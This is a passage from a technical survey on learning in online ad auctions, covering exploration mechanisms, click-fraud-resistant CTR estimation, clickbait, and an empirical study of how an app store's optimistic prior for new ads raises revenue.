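and their theorem allows $\varepsilon$ up to and including 1/3. The results agree, because the extra logarithm makes the free impressions grow slightly faster than the errors even at $\varepsilon = 1/3$. (The theorem also nominally includes $\varepsilon = 0$, but then the platform would explore in practically every round and couldn't be efficient.)

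With ten advertisers and $\varepsilon = 1/3$, the logarithm in the formula for $\eta$ keeps $\eta$ at 1 until about round 120 million, so the platform would give away essentially everything until then. The formula is convenient for the proof, but a platform that wanted to use the mechanism would have to choose a smaller constant.

In their other example, values follow random walks that can't fall below zero. The platform uses each advertiser's latest report as its estimate of their value, and the limit on $\varepsilon$ is again 1/3. But typical values in this model grow like $\sqrt t$, so the free impressions become more valuable over time and C1 is easier to satisfy. If values instead kept drifting within a fixed range, the estimation errors wouldn't shrink as exploration became rarer. Their sum would grow in proportion to $T$, faster than the value of the free impressions, so C1 would fail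 for any exploration rate that tends to zero.

Free impressions also attract advertisers who sign up repeatedly under new names. Nazerzadeh and colleagues suggest charging each advertiser by the click until it has a reliable history. They doubt that advertisers can easily create new identities, since the traffic eventually has to reach a legitimate business.

### A bound for finite runs

In *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) give a bound that holds for every run beyond a minimal length. They note that Nazerzadeh and colleagues give no rates. Their mechanism, VCG-Learn, alternates between short exploration phases and increasingly long exploitation phases. In each exploration phase, every advertiser gets every possible allocation at least once for free. In exploitation phases, the platform charges estimated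 VCG prices. With ten advertisers, one slot and a million rounds, about 3% of the rounds are free.

If the platform learns only from the free rounds, an advertiser who reports outcomes can gain at most

$$10\,\sigma\sqrt{\log(|\mathcal S|\,T)}\;K^{1/3}T^{2/3} + 4$$

by lying, however its rivals behave. Here $K$ is the length of an exploration phase, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of different allocations an advertiser can receive, and $\sigma$ measures how noisy the outcomes are. An advertiser who already knows its value can submit a bid at the start instead, and for that advertiser honesty is exactly optimal.

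The bound is still loose for realistic runs. If an impression brings in between $0 and $1, the bound allows a gain of about 41 cents per round over a million rounds, and about 5 cents per round over a billion. The real gain may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't establish that.

The platform can also learn from the exploitation rounds. In a simulation by Kandasamy and colleagues with ten advertisers and 3,000 rounds, this improved both welfare and the outcomes of individual participants. However, it makes the bound on the gain from lying 62 times as large for ten advertisers, and the bound then applies only if the rivals' reports follow a fixed pattern. Honest reporting is a fixed pattern, so it remains an approximate equilibrium. Kandasamy and colleagues recommend this version for advertisers who aren't expected to be very strategic.

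They also prove that some loss of order $T^{2/3}$ is unavoidable even when every advertiser is honest. The loss can fall on total welfare, the platform's revenue or the advertisers' profits, each compared with the outcome under VCG prices when values are known. The winner's price depends on how well the other advertisers would do without the winner, so the platform has to keep testing ads it would otherwise drop. A platform can protect its own revenue by setting prices on the high side, but then the advertisers bear the loss. In the earlier lower bounds for pay-per-click auctions, the $T^{2/3}$ came from the need to keep advertisers honest.

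### Leaving the learning to the advertisers

A platform doesn't need advertisers to report outcomes if it sells clicks in an ordinary second-price auction and lets each advertiser learn how often a click leads to a sale. *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning* (Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan) studies such a market with many advertisers.

Exact equilibrium analysis is intractable here because each advertiser would have to track what every rival believes and predict how it will react. Iyer and colleagues instead use a mean-field equilibrium, in which each advertiser treats its rivals' bids as random draws from a fixed distribution and bids optimally against them. In equilibrium, the resulting bids have the same distribution that the advertisers assumed. This assumption is close to the information advertisers have in practice. Google's bid simulator, for example, gave them aggregate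 data about competing bids but no details about individual rivals.

Let $s$ be the advertiser's current belief about its value and $\mu(s)$ the expected value under that belief. Let $V(s)$ be its expected future profit, and $\beta$ the probability that it stays in the market for another auction. The optimal bid is

$$b = \mu(s) + \beta\left[\mu(s)V(s^+) + (1-\mu(s))V(s^-) - V(s)\right],$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the beliefs after a sale and after a click without one. The added term is the value of one more observation. It has the same form as in Li and colleagues' formula for a single advertiser, and the earlier two-round example carries over directly. With a uniform prior on the value and a uniform random price, the expected value is 1/2 and the learning term is 1/72, so the best first bid is 37/72.

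As in Li and colleagues' model, the learning term is never negative. The online supplement to *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning* proves this by comparing the best strategy with the strategy of an advertiser who ignores what it learns.

Advertisers in this market have no motive to influence what anyone else learns, because the platform doesn't use their sales data and a single bid has almost no effect on a large market. Iyer and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, and that the most an advertiser in a finite market could gain by deviating from it tends to zero as the number of advertisers grows. This result doesn't help with search terms on which only two or three advertisers compete, where advertisers again have the strategic motives that Choi and Sayedi describe.

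Advertisers pay for their own exploration here, as they do in the dynamic pivot mechanism, so a reserve price keeps out those with low expected values, some of whom would have discovered that their value was high. In numerical examples, a platform that accounted for this when choosing its reserve increased revenue by 15–30% more than one that ignored it. Switching to another standard format, such as a first-price auction, doesn't raise the highest revenue the platform can achieve in equilibrium.

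### When the bidders are learning algorithms

Many advertisers bid through software, which may have to learn how to bid even if the value of a click is known. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that such bidders may need exploration too. In its model, two bidders with fixed values use no-regret algorithms, which shift towards the bids that would have done best so far. After every round, each algorithm learns what every possible bid would have earned.

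In a second-price auction, the runner-up may never learn to bid its value. Suppose a click is worth 1 dollar to one bidder and 50 cents to the other. The stronger bidder's algorithm soon settles on bids above 50 cents. The weaker bidder then loses with any bid up to its value, so bids of 10 cents and 50 cents both earn nothing and its algorithm doesn't learn to prefer the higher one. Because the winner pays the weaker bidder's bid, the platform collects less than 50 cents on average.

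Aggarwal and colleagues prove that every non-degenerate deterministic truthful auction has this problem when bidders use multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, and the winner learns at least as fast as the runner-up. A runner-up that learns faster does reach truthful bidding in many auctions, including the second-price auction. The runner-up also reaches it if values change enough. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) shows that when values come from a distribution, a broad class of learning algorithms converges to truthful bidding in second-price auctions after an initial exploration phase.

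When values are stable, the platform can remedy this by randomising the auction so that an honest bid earns strictly more than any other. For instance, it could occasionally pick a bidder and a price at random, and sell that bidder the slot at that price if its bid is high enough. Even a weak bidder then earns more by bidding its value than by bidding less.

This randomness costs revenue. If the platform uses it in a share $\varepsilon$ of all $T$ rounds, a typical algorithm needs roughly $\sqrt T/\varepsilon$ rounds to learn, and the random rounds lose about $\varepsilon T$. The best choice is $\varepsilon = T^{-1/4}$, which gives a loss of order $T^{3/4}$. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no truthful auction that stays the same throughout can do better, up to logarithmic factors. If the platform instead starts with a heavily randomised auction and switches to the second-price auction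 at a time fixed in advance, the loss falls to about $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, the two losses are on the order of 30,000 and 1,000, respectively.

Aggarwal and colleagues don't consider unknown CTRs, but their result seems to create a problem for auctions with separate exploration phases. The free rounds don't depend on bids, so a bidding algorithm can't learn anything from them. The later rounds are deterministic second-price auctions with fixed estimates, in which the runner-up stops learning. Devanur and Kakade's revenue guarantee assumes honest bids, so the platform could earn less with algorithmic bidders. Posterior sampling should cause less trouble because its random draws sometimes let the runner-up win, although this effect fades as the estimates become more precise.

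### Fraudulent clicks

Fake clicks, made without any interest in the ad, can also make the platform's evidence false. A competitor might click this way to run up an advertiser's bill. In a pay-per-click auction, each fake click costs the advertiser money at once, but it also raises the ad's estimated CTR, which makes later clicks cheaper. Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, in *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates*, asked when these two effects cancel out.

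Fake clicks don't change the advertiser's total payment if the platform estimates the CTR from the number of impressions it takes to get a click. In the simplest version, the estimate is 1 divided by the number of impressions since the last click. If the runner-up's score is 3 cents, a click that comes 50 impressions after the previous one costs $50 \times 3$ cents, or 1.50 dollars. If a fraudster adds a click after 20 impressions, the advertiser pays 60 cents for the fake click and 90 cents for the real one 30 impressions later, which is still 1.50 dollars in total. The advertiser always pays 3 cents per impression, whatever the pattern of clicks.

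A platform would normally average over several recent clicks to make the estimate less erratic. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the result still holds if older clicks lose weight fast enough. Even a fraudster who knows every future click can't raise the average payment per impression by more than an amount that tends to zero over a long run.

A fraudster can exploit the more obvious method, which takes the click frequency over a fixed number of recent impressions, by clicking on its fake impressions throughout one such window and not at all in the next, so that the estimate always lags behind. When the fraudster stops clicking, the estimate is too high at first and real clicks are cheap, but when the fraudster starts again, the estimate is too low and the advertiser pays too much for many fake clicks. By the formula in the paper, if a tenth of all impressions are fake and the real CTR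 is 2%, this raises the average payment per impression by about 28%.

These results cover one slot and assume that the same ad keeps winning and the runner-up's score stays fixed. They rule out fraud that changes the price, but an advertiser could still use fraud to change the winner, for example by clicking on its own ad to raise its estimated CTR.

Immorlica and colleagues point out that the same idea can keep advertisers honest about sales. If the platform estimates the sales rate from the number of impressions between reported sales, an advertiser that hides every second sale pays about twice as much for each sale it reports. It can still leave without paying for the impressions since its last reported sale, but this sum is small over a long run if it reports regularly. An advertiser that stopped reporting altogether would pay nothing and keep the slot in their model, but in a real auction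 its estimated sales rate would fall and it would soon lose the slot.

### Clickbait

Clicks from real users can still be misleading if a headline or picture promises more than the page delivers. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for sites that recommend videos, hotels or products. In its model there are no payments, and each provider wants as many clicks as possible.

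Provider $i$'s item has a fixed average value $\mu_i$ to users who click on it, and the provider chooses its click rate $s_i$ once, through the description. The site likes clicks on good items but dislikes misleading descriptions. In the paper's main example, its benefit from showing an item is $s\mu - \lambda(s-\mu)^2$, which is highest at a click rate of

$$s^*(\mu) = \left(1 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)\mu.$$

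If $\lambda = 5$ and the best item has a value of 0.8, the site benefits most from a click rate of 0.88. But if the site always recommends the best item, the provider's best choice is a click rate of 1, and the site loses about 11% of its potential benefit in every round. Better estimates can't prevent this, because the loss occurs even if the site knows every item's value from the start.

The remedy, UCB-S, adds a threat of elimination to the usual UCB rule. The site recommends the item with the highest upper confidence bound on its post-click value. It permanently drops an item once the data show that the item's click rate can't be the desired one, given what the site knows about its value. If the site drops every item, it chooses among all of them at random for the remaining rounds.

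Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ items, the best item's click rate in any equilibrium is within about $\sqrt{k\log T/T}$ of the desired rate. A weaker item's click rate can deviate by an amount proportional to how far the item trails the best one. The site shows weaker items less often, so it takes longer to detect the deviation, and their owners have less to lose. For the same reason, the site loses little from this dishonesty. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{kT\log T}$ in every equilibrium, which is close to the best possible.

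Four simulated providers adjusted their click rates by trial and error over 20 runs of 50,000 rounds each. Under UCB-S, the best item's click rate ended up close to the desired rate, and the lower an item's quality, the further its rate was from the desired one. Under ordinary UCB, all four click rates stayed near the maximum. At first UCB-S did worse than UCB, because the site dropped so many items that it often had to choose at random. The theory doesn't cover providers who change their descriptions during a run, for example by starting out honest to build up a good record.

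In a pay-per-click auction, the price already removes much of the incentive for clickbait. Suppose a misleading headline doubles an ad's CTR from 2% to 4% without bringing more sales. Each click is then worth half as much to the advertiser, so an honest bid also halves. Once the platform has learned the new CTR, the ad's score is the same as before. The price per click halves, because the platform divides the runner-up's score by a CTR estimate that is twice as high, so the advertiser pays the same expected price per impression and gains nothing from the headline.

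An ad platform that still wanted to screen for misleading ads would find UCB-S hard to apply, because the rule requires the site to observe an item's value after the click, for example from how long users watch a video. When the value is a sale on the advertiser's own website, the platform has to rely on the advertiser's report, and an advertiser with a misleading ad could overstate its sales.

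## What a live auction with posterior sampling shows

Theory shows that a patient advertiser can profit by bidding against a platform's learning rule, but it can't show how many real advertisers do. The most direct evidence comes from Rashid and colleagues' study of an app store that ranks ads by posterior sampling. The store has over 70% of the Android app store market in a large Asian country and more than 40 million monthly active users. It sells one sponsored slot per search and charges per install, so the install rate replaces the CTR. For each keyword it bids on, a new ad starts with a separate Beta(1,9) prior, which has a mean of 10%.

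The store's records contain both losing and winning bids, the random draws, and the platform's current belief about each ad. These records let Rashid and colleagues simulate what would have happened if the platform had explored more or less.

### From bids to values

The simulations cover 1,800 keywords with 5.18 million impressions in one week. Rashid and colleagues left out searches for a particular app by name, where one advertiser usually dominates. The remaining searches bring in 27% of total revenue, and the 1,800 keywords account for 70% of that, or about a fifth of the total. The medians per keyword for the week were 1,434 impressions, 9 installs, 37 advertisers and 20 advertisers new to the keyword.

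A simulation needs each ad's true install rate and each advertiser's value for an install. Rashid and colleagues set the install rate to the share of an ad's impressions that led to an install over six months, and the value to the advertiser's average bid on the keyword. Because the auction is per-round truthful, an advertiser who ignores the future does best by bidding their value. Bids also varied little, and in 38% of cases an advertiser bid the same amount on a keyword all week.

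The install rates are less certain. The median new ad has an estimated rate of 0.0013, and one new ad in five got fewer than 100 impressions in six months. With 100 impressions, an ad with a true rate of 0.0013 has an 88% chance of getting no installs. The simulation then treats that ad as worthless, while treating an ad that got installs by luck as excellent. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates how much ads differ and how much the platform gains by telling them apart. Rashid and colleagues get similar rates when they correct for the way the auction chose which ads to show, but this correction doesn't remove the noise from small samples.

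### Why optimism pays

Every simulation uses a Beta(1, β) prior, where a smaller β makes the platform more optimistic about new ads. Welfare is highest at a prior mean of 0.002, which is above the median new ad's rate. Even a platform that cares only about welfare should therefore start out slightly optimistic.

Revenue is highest at a prior mean of 0.1, where it is about 32% higher than at 0.002, while welfare is about 5% lower. The store already uses this prior, which is the most optimistic one in the main simulations. Rashid and colleagues expect revenue to keep rising at higher prior means. On their rounded figures, advertisers' total profit is about a sixth lower at 0.1 than at 0.002. Advertisers lose more than 1.50 for every 1.00 the platform gains, because the platform also shows worse ads.

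The extra revenue comes from auctions that new ads lose. When a new ad finishes second, its inflated score sets the winner's price, and revenue from these auctions rises with the prior. Revenue from auctions that new ads win falls, though by less. The payment rule suggests why it falls. If an ad with a true rate of 0.0013 wins on a draw of 0.05, the platform divides the runner-up's score by 0.05 to get the price per install, but collects that price only 0.13% of the time. On average, it gets 2.6% of the runner-up's score.

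The inflated estimate also falls slowly. After 100 impressions, the platform's estimate for such an ad is still about 0.010, or eight times the true rate. A typical keyword gets only 1,434 impressions a week, split among 37 advertisers, so the estimates for many ads stay too high for the whole simulated week.

This comparison changes both the prior's mean and its weight. Beta(1,499) has a mean of 0.002 and carries as much weight as 500 impressions, while Beta(1,9) has a mean of 0.1 and carries as much as 10. With Beta(1,499), the platform therefore starts out less optimistic and updates its estimates more slowly. A prior with a low mean and little weight might do better on welfare, but the simulations don't include one.

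The 32% difference also depends on how the simulation works. In a February 2025 draft, Rashid and colleagues compared the same two priors and found a difference of about 20%. In the current version, letting advertisers' values vary from auction to auction changes revenue by less than 2%. Daily spending caps lower revenue, but revenue still rises strongly with the prior.

### One prior per keyword, or UCB

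The platform has the most to gain on keywords where the winner is far ahead. The runner-up's score is most commonly 60–70% of the winner's, but on some keywords it is below 10%. An optimistic prior can lift a new ad into second place on those keywords with little risk that it wins.

A platform that sets a separate prior for each keyword can limit optimism to the keywords where it raises revenue. Rashid and colleagues find that tailored priors can almost triple revenue among the quarter of keywords with the widest gaps, while lowering welfare by less than 1%. Among the quarter with the narrowest gaps, tailored priors bring in about 5% more revenue than the best single prior. Both revenue gains would probably be smaller in practice, because Rashid and colleagues chose the priors and measured the gains on the same week of data, whereas a platform would have to choose its priors in advance.

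They also simulated a UCB version of the auction, with the estimate

$$\frac{c_i}{N_i+1} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{N_i+1}}$$

for an ad with $c_i$ installs in $N_i$ impressions, where $\rho$ sets the amount of exploration. With $\rho = 0.04$, new ads get 18% of impressions, the same share as under posterior sampling with the store's prior. Revenue is about 25% higher, and welfare is slightly higher too. But UCB involves the same trade-off as posterior sampling, since a larger $\rho$ raises revenue at the expense of welfare.

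| Simulated auction | Revenue | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior sampling, prior mean 0.002 | 100 | 100 |
| Posterior sampling, prior mean 0.1 | 132 | about 95 |
| UCB, $\rho = 0.04$ | about 165 | slightly above 95 |

The gain has the same source as the one Feng and colleagues derived in theory. The average error in the losers' estimates shrinks towards zero over the week under posterior sampling, whereas under UCB their estimates stay too high, which keeps the winner's price up.

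The 25% figure depends on advertisers bidding honestly. In theory, a patient advertiser with a clear lead can lower its price under UCB by bidding low throughout. Rashid and colleagues simulated patient advertisers, but only for posterior sampling.

### How far ahead advertisers plan

Rashid and colleagues tested for patience in three ways. The first concerns incumbents, the advertisers already established on a keyword. If an optimistic prior for a new ad pushes up an incumbent's price, a patient incumbent might bid less for a while so that the new ad wins and the platform corrects its estimate. They compared hourly bids with prices in the previous hour, using new ads' estimated rates to isolate the price rises that new ads caused, and found no response in incumbents' bids.

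The second test concerns new ads that are better than the prior predicts. Their advertisers would gain by bidding high at first and lower later, but Rashid and colleagues found no significant downward trend in their bids.

Both tests look for changes in bids, so they would miss an advertiser who bids 10% below value all week. The second is also too imprecise to rule out the overbidding that theory predicts. Its 95% confidence interval includes a fall of about 1,160 currency units over the week, which is 4% of a bid of 30,000, or about as much as the best first overbid in Hummel and McAfee's simulation. (Bids on this platform range from under 10,000 to over 100,000.)

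The third test estimates a discount factor for one advertiser per keyword, the incumbent with the highest true score. It works as follows:

1. Rashid and colleagues estimate from the data how each advertiser's bid depends on its own record and on the last competing score it faced.
2. For each of the incumbent's auctions, they simulate the future twice, once from the actual result and once from the opposite one. If the incumbent won, they make it lose, and if it lost, they make it win. Afterwards everyone bids according to the estimated pattern.
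3. For a given discount factor $\delta$ and value $v$, they calculate the incumbent's discounted profit on both paths.
4. They choose the $\delta$ and $v$ that minimise

$$Q(\delta, v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max\{0,\; V_t^{\text{opposite}} - V_t^{\text{actual}}\}^2.$$

An advertiser who bids well shouldn't be able to gain by reversing a result. If the advertiser could have gained under some pair of $\delta$ and $v$, that pair poorly describes what it wants.

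The method distinguishes patience from a low value by using the difference between losing to a new ad and losing to an established one. A loss to a new ad typically lowers the next price much more, so a patient incumbent should be more willing to lose to new ads, while an impatient one should care only about the current price.

The estimate is exactly zero for 93.6% of the incumbents, and above 0.9 for 3.7%. The second group accounts for about 6.3% of revenue.

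The estimated discount factor is zero apparently because most advertisers don't act on the link between today's result and tomorrow's price. They may not know that the link exists, or they may set a bid and leave it. The estimate can't describe how these firms value money over time, because a typical keyword has an auction every seven minutes, and an advertiser who discounts profits by 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.999999 per auction.

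The method's estimate of $\delta$ may also be biased towards zero. At $\delta = 0$, only the current auction matters, while at higher values $Q$ includes simulated future profits. Because $Q$ squares the gains and leaves out the losses, random error in those profits raises $Q$ on average. Rashid and colleagues use the same random numbers on both paths, which reduces the error. Running the method on artificial advertisers with a known discount factor would show how much bias remains.

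### What patience would be worth

Rashid and colleagues also calculate when an incumbent would profit from deliberately losing an auction. The incumbent gives up the profit from that auction, which they estimate at about 50% of the price. If the winner was a new ad, the incumbent's price then falls by 2.7%. The lower price lasts for at most about 70 auctions, because by then another new ad has usually risen to the top. The loss is profitable only if the discount factor is above about 0.95, or about 0.98 for an average rival.

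Any firm that values next week's profits meets this condition, so by this calculation most incumbents pass up a small profit. Over 70 auctions, a price cut of 2.7% saves the incumbent almost four times its profit from a single auction. After subtracting the profit from the auction it gave up, the incumbent gains about 4% of what it would have earned from winning all 70. The 70 auctions take only about eight hours, so an advertiser who checks its campaign once a day couldn't exploit this even if it understood the auction perfectly.

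To see how much revenue the platform could lose to far-sighted bidding, Rashid and colleagues reran the simulations with a discount factor of 0.9999 for the leading incumbent on every keyword. These incumbents bid low when losing would improve their future prices. At low priors, this barely changes revenue, because new ads' scores contain little optimism for the incumbents to correct. The difference grows as the prior rises, but revenue keeps rising too. At the highest prior tested, which is above 0.1, revenue is about 9% lower than with short-sighted bidding.

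These simulations allow for only one patient advertiser per keyword. Everyone else bids a constant amount, so new advertisers don't overbid to get tested, and several incumbents can't all hold back at once.

Even so, the results suggest that this store has little reason to guarantee truthfulness over the whole run. Under Devanur and Kakade's formula for the length of the free phase, a platform with 37 ads and 1,434 impressions would have to give away about 1,400 impressions, or nearly the whole week's supply. If it treated six months as a single run, it would still give away more than a third of its impressions. Both losses are much larger than the 9% loss under an extreme prior.

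The conclusion is less secure for platforms where software does the bidding. Rashid and colleagues report that advertisers on this store managed their budgets by hand, with no sign of the automated pacing that is now common elsewhere. A program can adjust bids every few minutes, so a price cut that lasts eight hours is long enough to exploit. Even without a model of the auction, a program that occasionally tried a lower bid and tracked profit over the following day could learn that losing sometimes increases profit.

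The simulations also hold the set of advertisers in each auction fixed. An incumbent that pays more because of an optimistic prior may eventually spend its money elsewhere, and one week of data can't show this.

### An experiment with new ads on a video platform

*Cold Start to Improve Market Thickness on Online Advertising Platforms* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests a different part of the question: how advertisers respond when a platform gives new ads more exposure. The experiment ran for eight days in May 2020 on a large video-sharing platform. A new ad there is more likely to stay if it gets more sales or app installs in its first three days, up to about ten. The algorithm therefore adds a "shadow bid" to a new ad's bid when it ranks the ads, to help the ad reach ten sales or installs. The platform doesn't charge the advertiser for the shadow bid.

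To keep treated and untreated ads from competing for the same users, Ye and colleagues randomised both ads and users, and showed treated ads only to treated users. Otherwise, treated ads would have taken impressions from untreated ones, making the algorithm look more effective than it was. In their simulations, this could overstate the effect by 120%.

The share of new ads that reached ten sales or installs rose from 2.7% to 4.4%, but the platform's short-term revenue fell by 0.7%. After the experiment and its shadow bids ended, the treated ads stayed active about 3% longer and earned the platform about 34% more per ad. From these results, Ye and colleagues estimate by simulation that revenue would rise by at least 5.35% in the long run if the platform used the algorithm for all new ads.

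In the app store simulations, by contrast, favouring new ads raises revenue immediately. The payment rules probably explain much of the difference. The video platform charges the winner based on the winner's own bid, so a boost to a losing ad doesn't raise anyone's price. The platform has to earn its money back later, from better estimates and from ads that stay.

Ye and colleagues also followed 4,340 advertisers over the next few weeks and found no significant change in their bids. This is weak evidence of honesty, because the standard error is eleven times the size of the estimate. Eight days also gave advertisers little time to notice the new rule. Ye and colleagues warn that advertisers might come to expect the extra exposure and change their behaviour. They could, for example, relaunch old ads as new ones.

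### Exploration as a way to raise prices

The app store's prior mean for a new ad's install rate is 10%, while the actual average is 0.35%. Advertisers who know that a platform must test new ads might accept some cost from the testing, but learning alone can't justify that gap, since welfare in the simulations is highest with a prior mean of 0.2%. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the prior works as a hidden pricing tool, much like a reserve price. With a high enough prior, the winner pays almost its own bid in a nominally second-price auction.

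Rashid and colleagues compare this to an auctioneer who announces a second-price auction and secretly charges winners their own bids. The app store needs no such deception, because it can raise prices through its choice of prior while following its stated payment rule exactly. They suggest that a regulator could regard a prior far above actual install rates as an abuse of the learning process. They propose disclosure as a possible remedy but don't specify what platforms should disclose.

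The platform could simply publish the prior mean next to the average rate that new ads actually achieve, which for this store would be 10% and 0.35%. Advertisers could then see that part of their price comes from the platform's optimistic prior, and could consider this when comparing platforms. Their best bid in any single round would stay the same.

More detailed disclosure could make bidding less honest. An incumbent that wants to lose at the right moment has to know when the runner-up is a new ad with an inflated estimate. If the platform published its current estimates for every ad, bidding software could time its losses precisely. Platforms often object that disclosure would let advertisers game the system, and here the objection is partly right. It doesn't apply to the prior mean and the average rate, which contain no information about any particular auction.

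In the antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to report regularly to a technical committee and the plaintiffs on changes to its auction for search text ads. For each change, Google must include its public disclosure or explain why none is necessary, and the plaintiffs can challenge disclosures they consider inadequate. Google doesn't have to report experiments, only the changes that result from them, and public disclosures must not reveal its trade secrets. The judgment leaves it to the plaintiffs to propose which types of change Google must report, so it doesn't settle whether Google would have to report a more optimistic prior for new ads.
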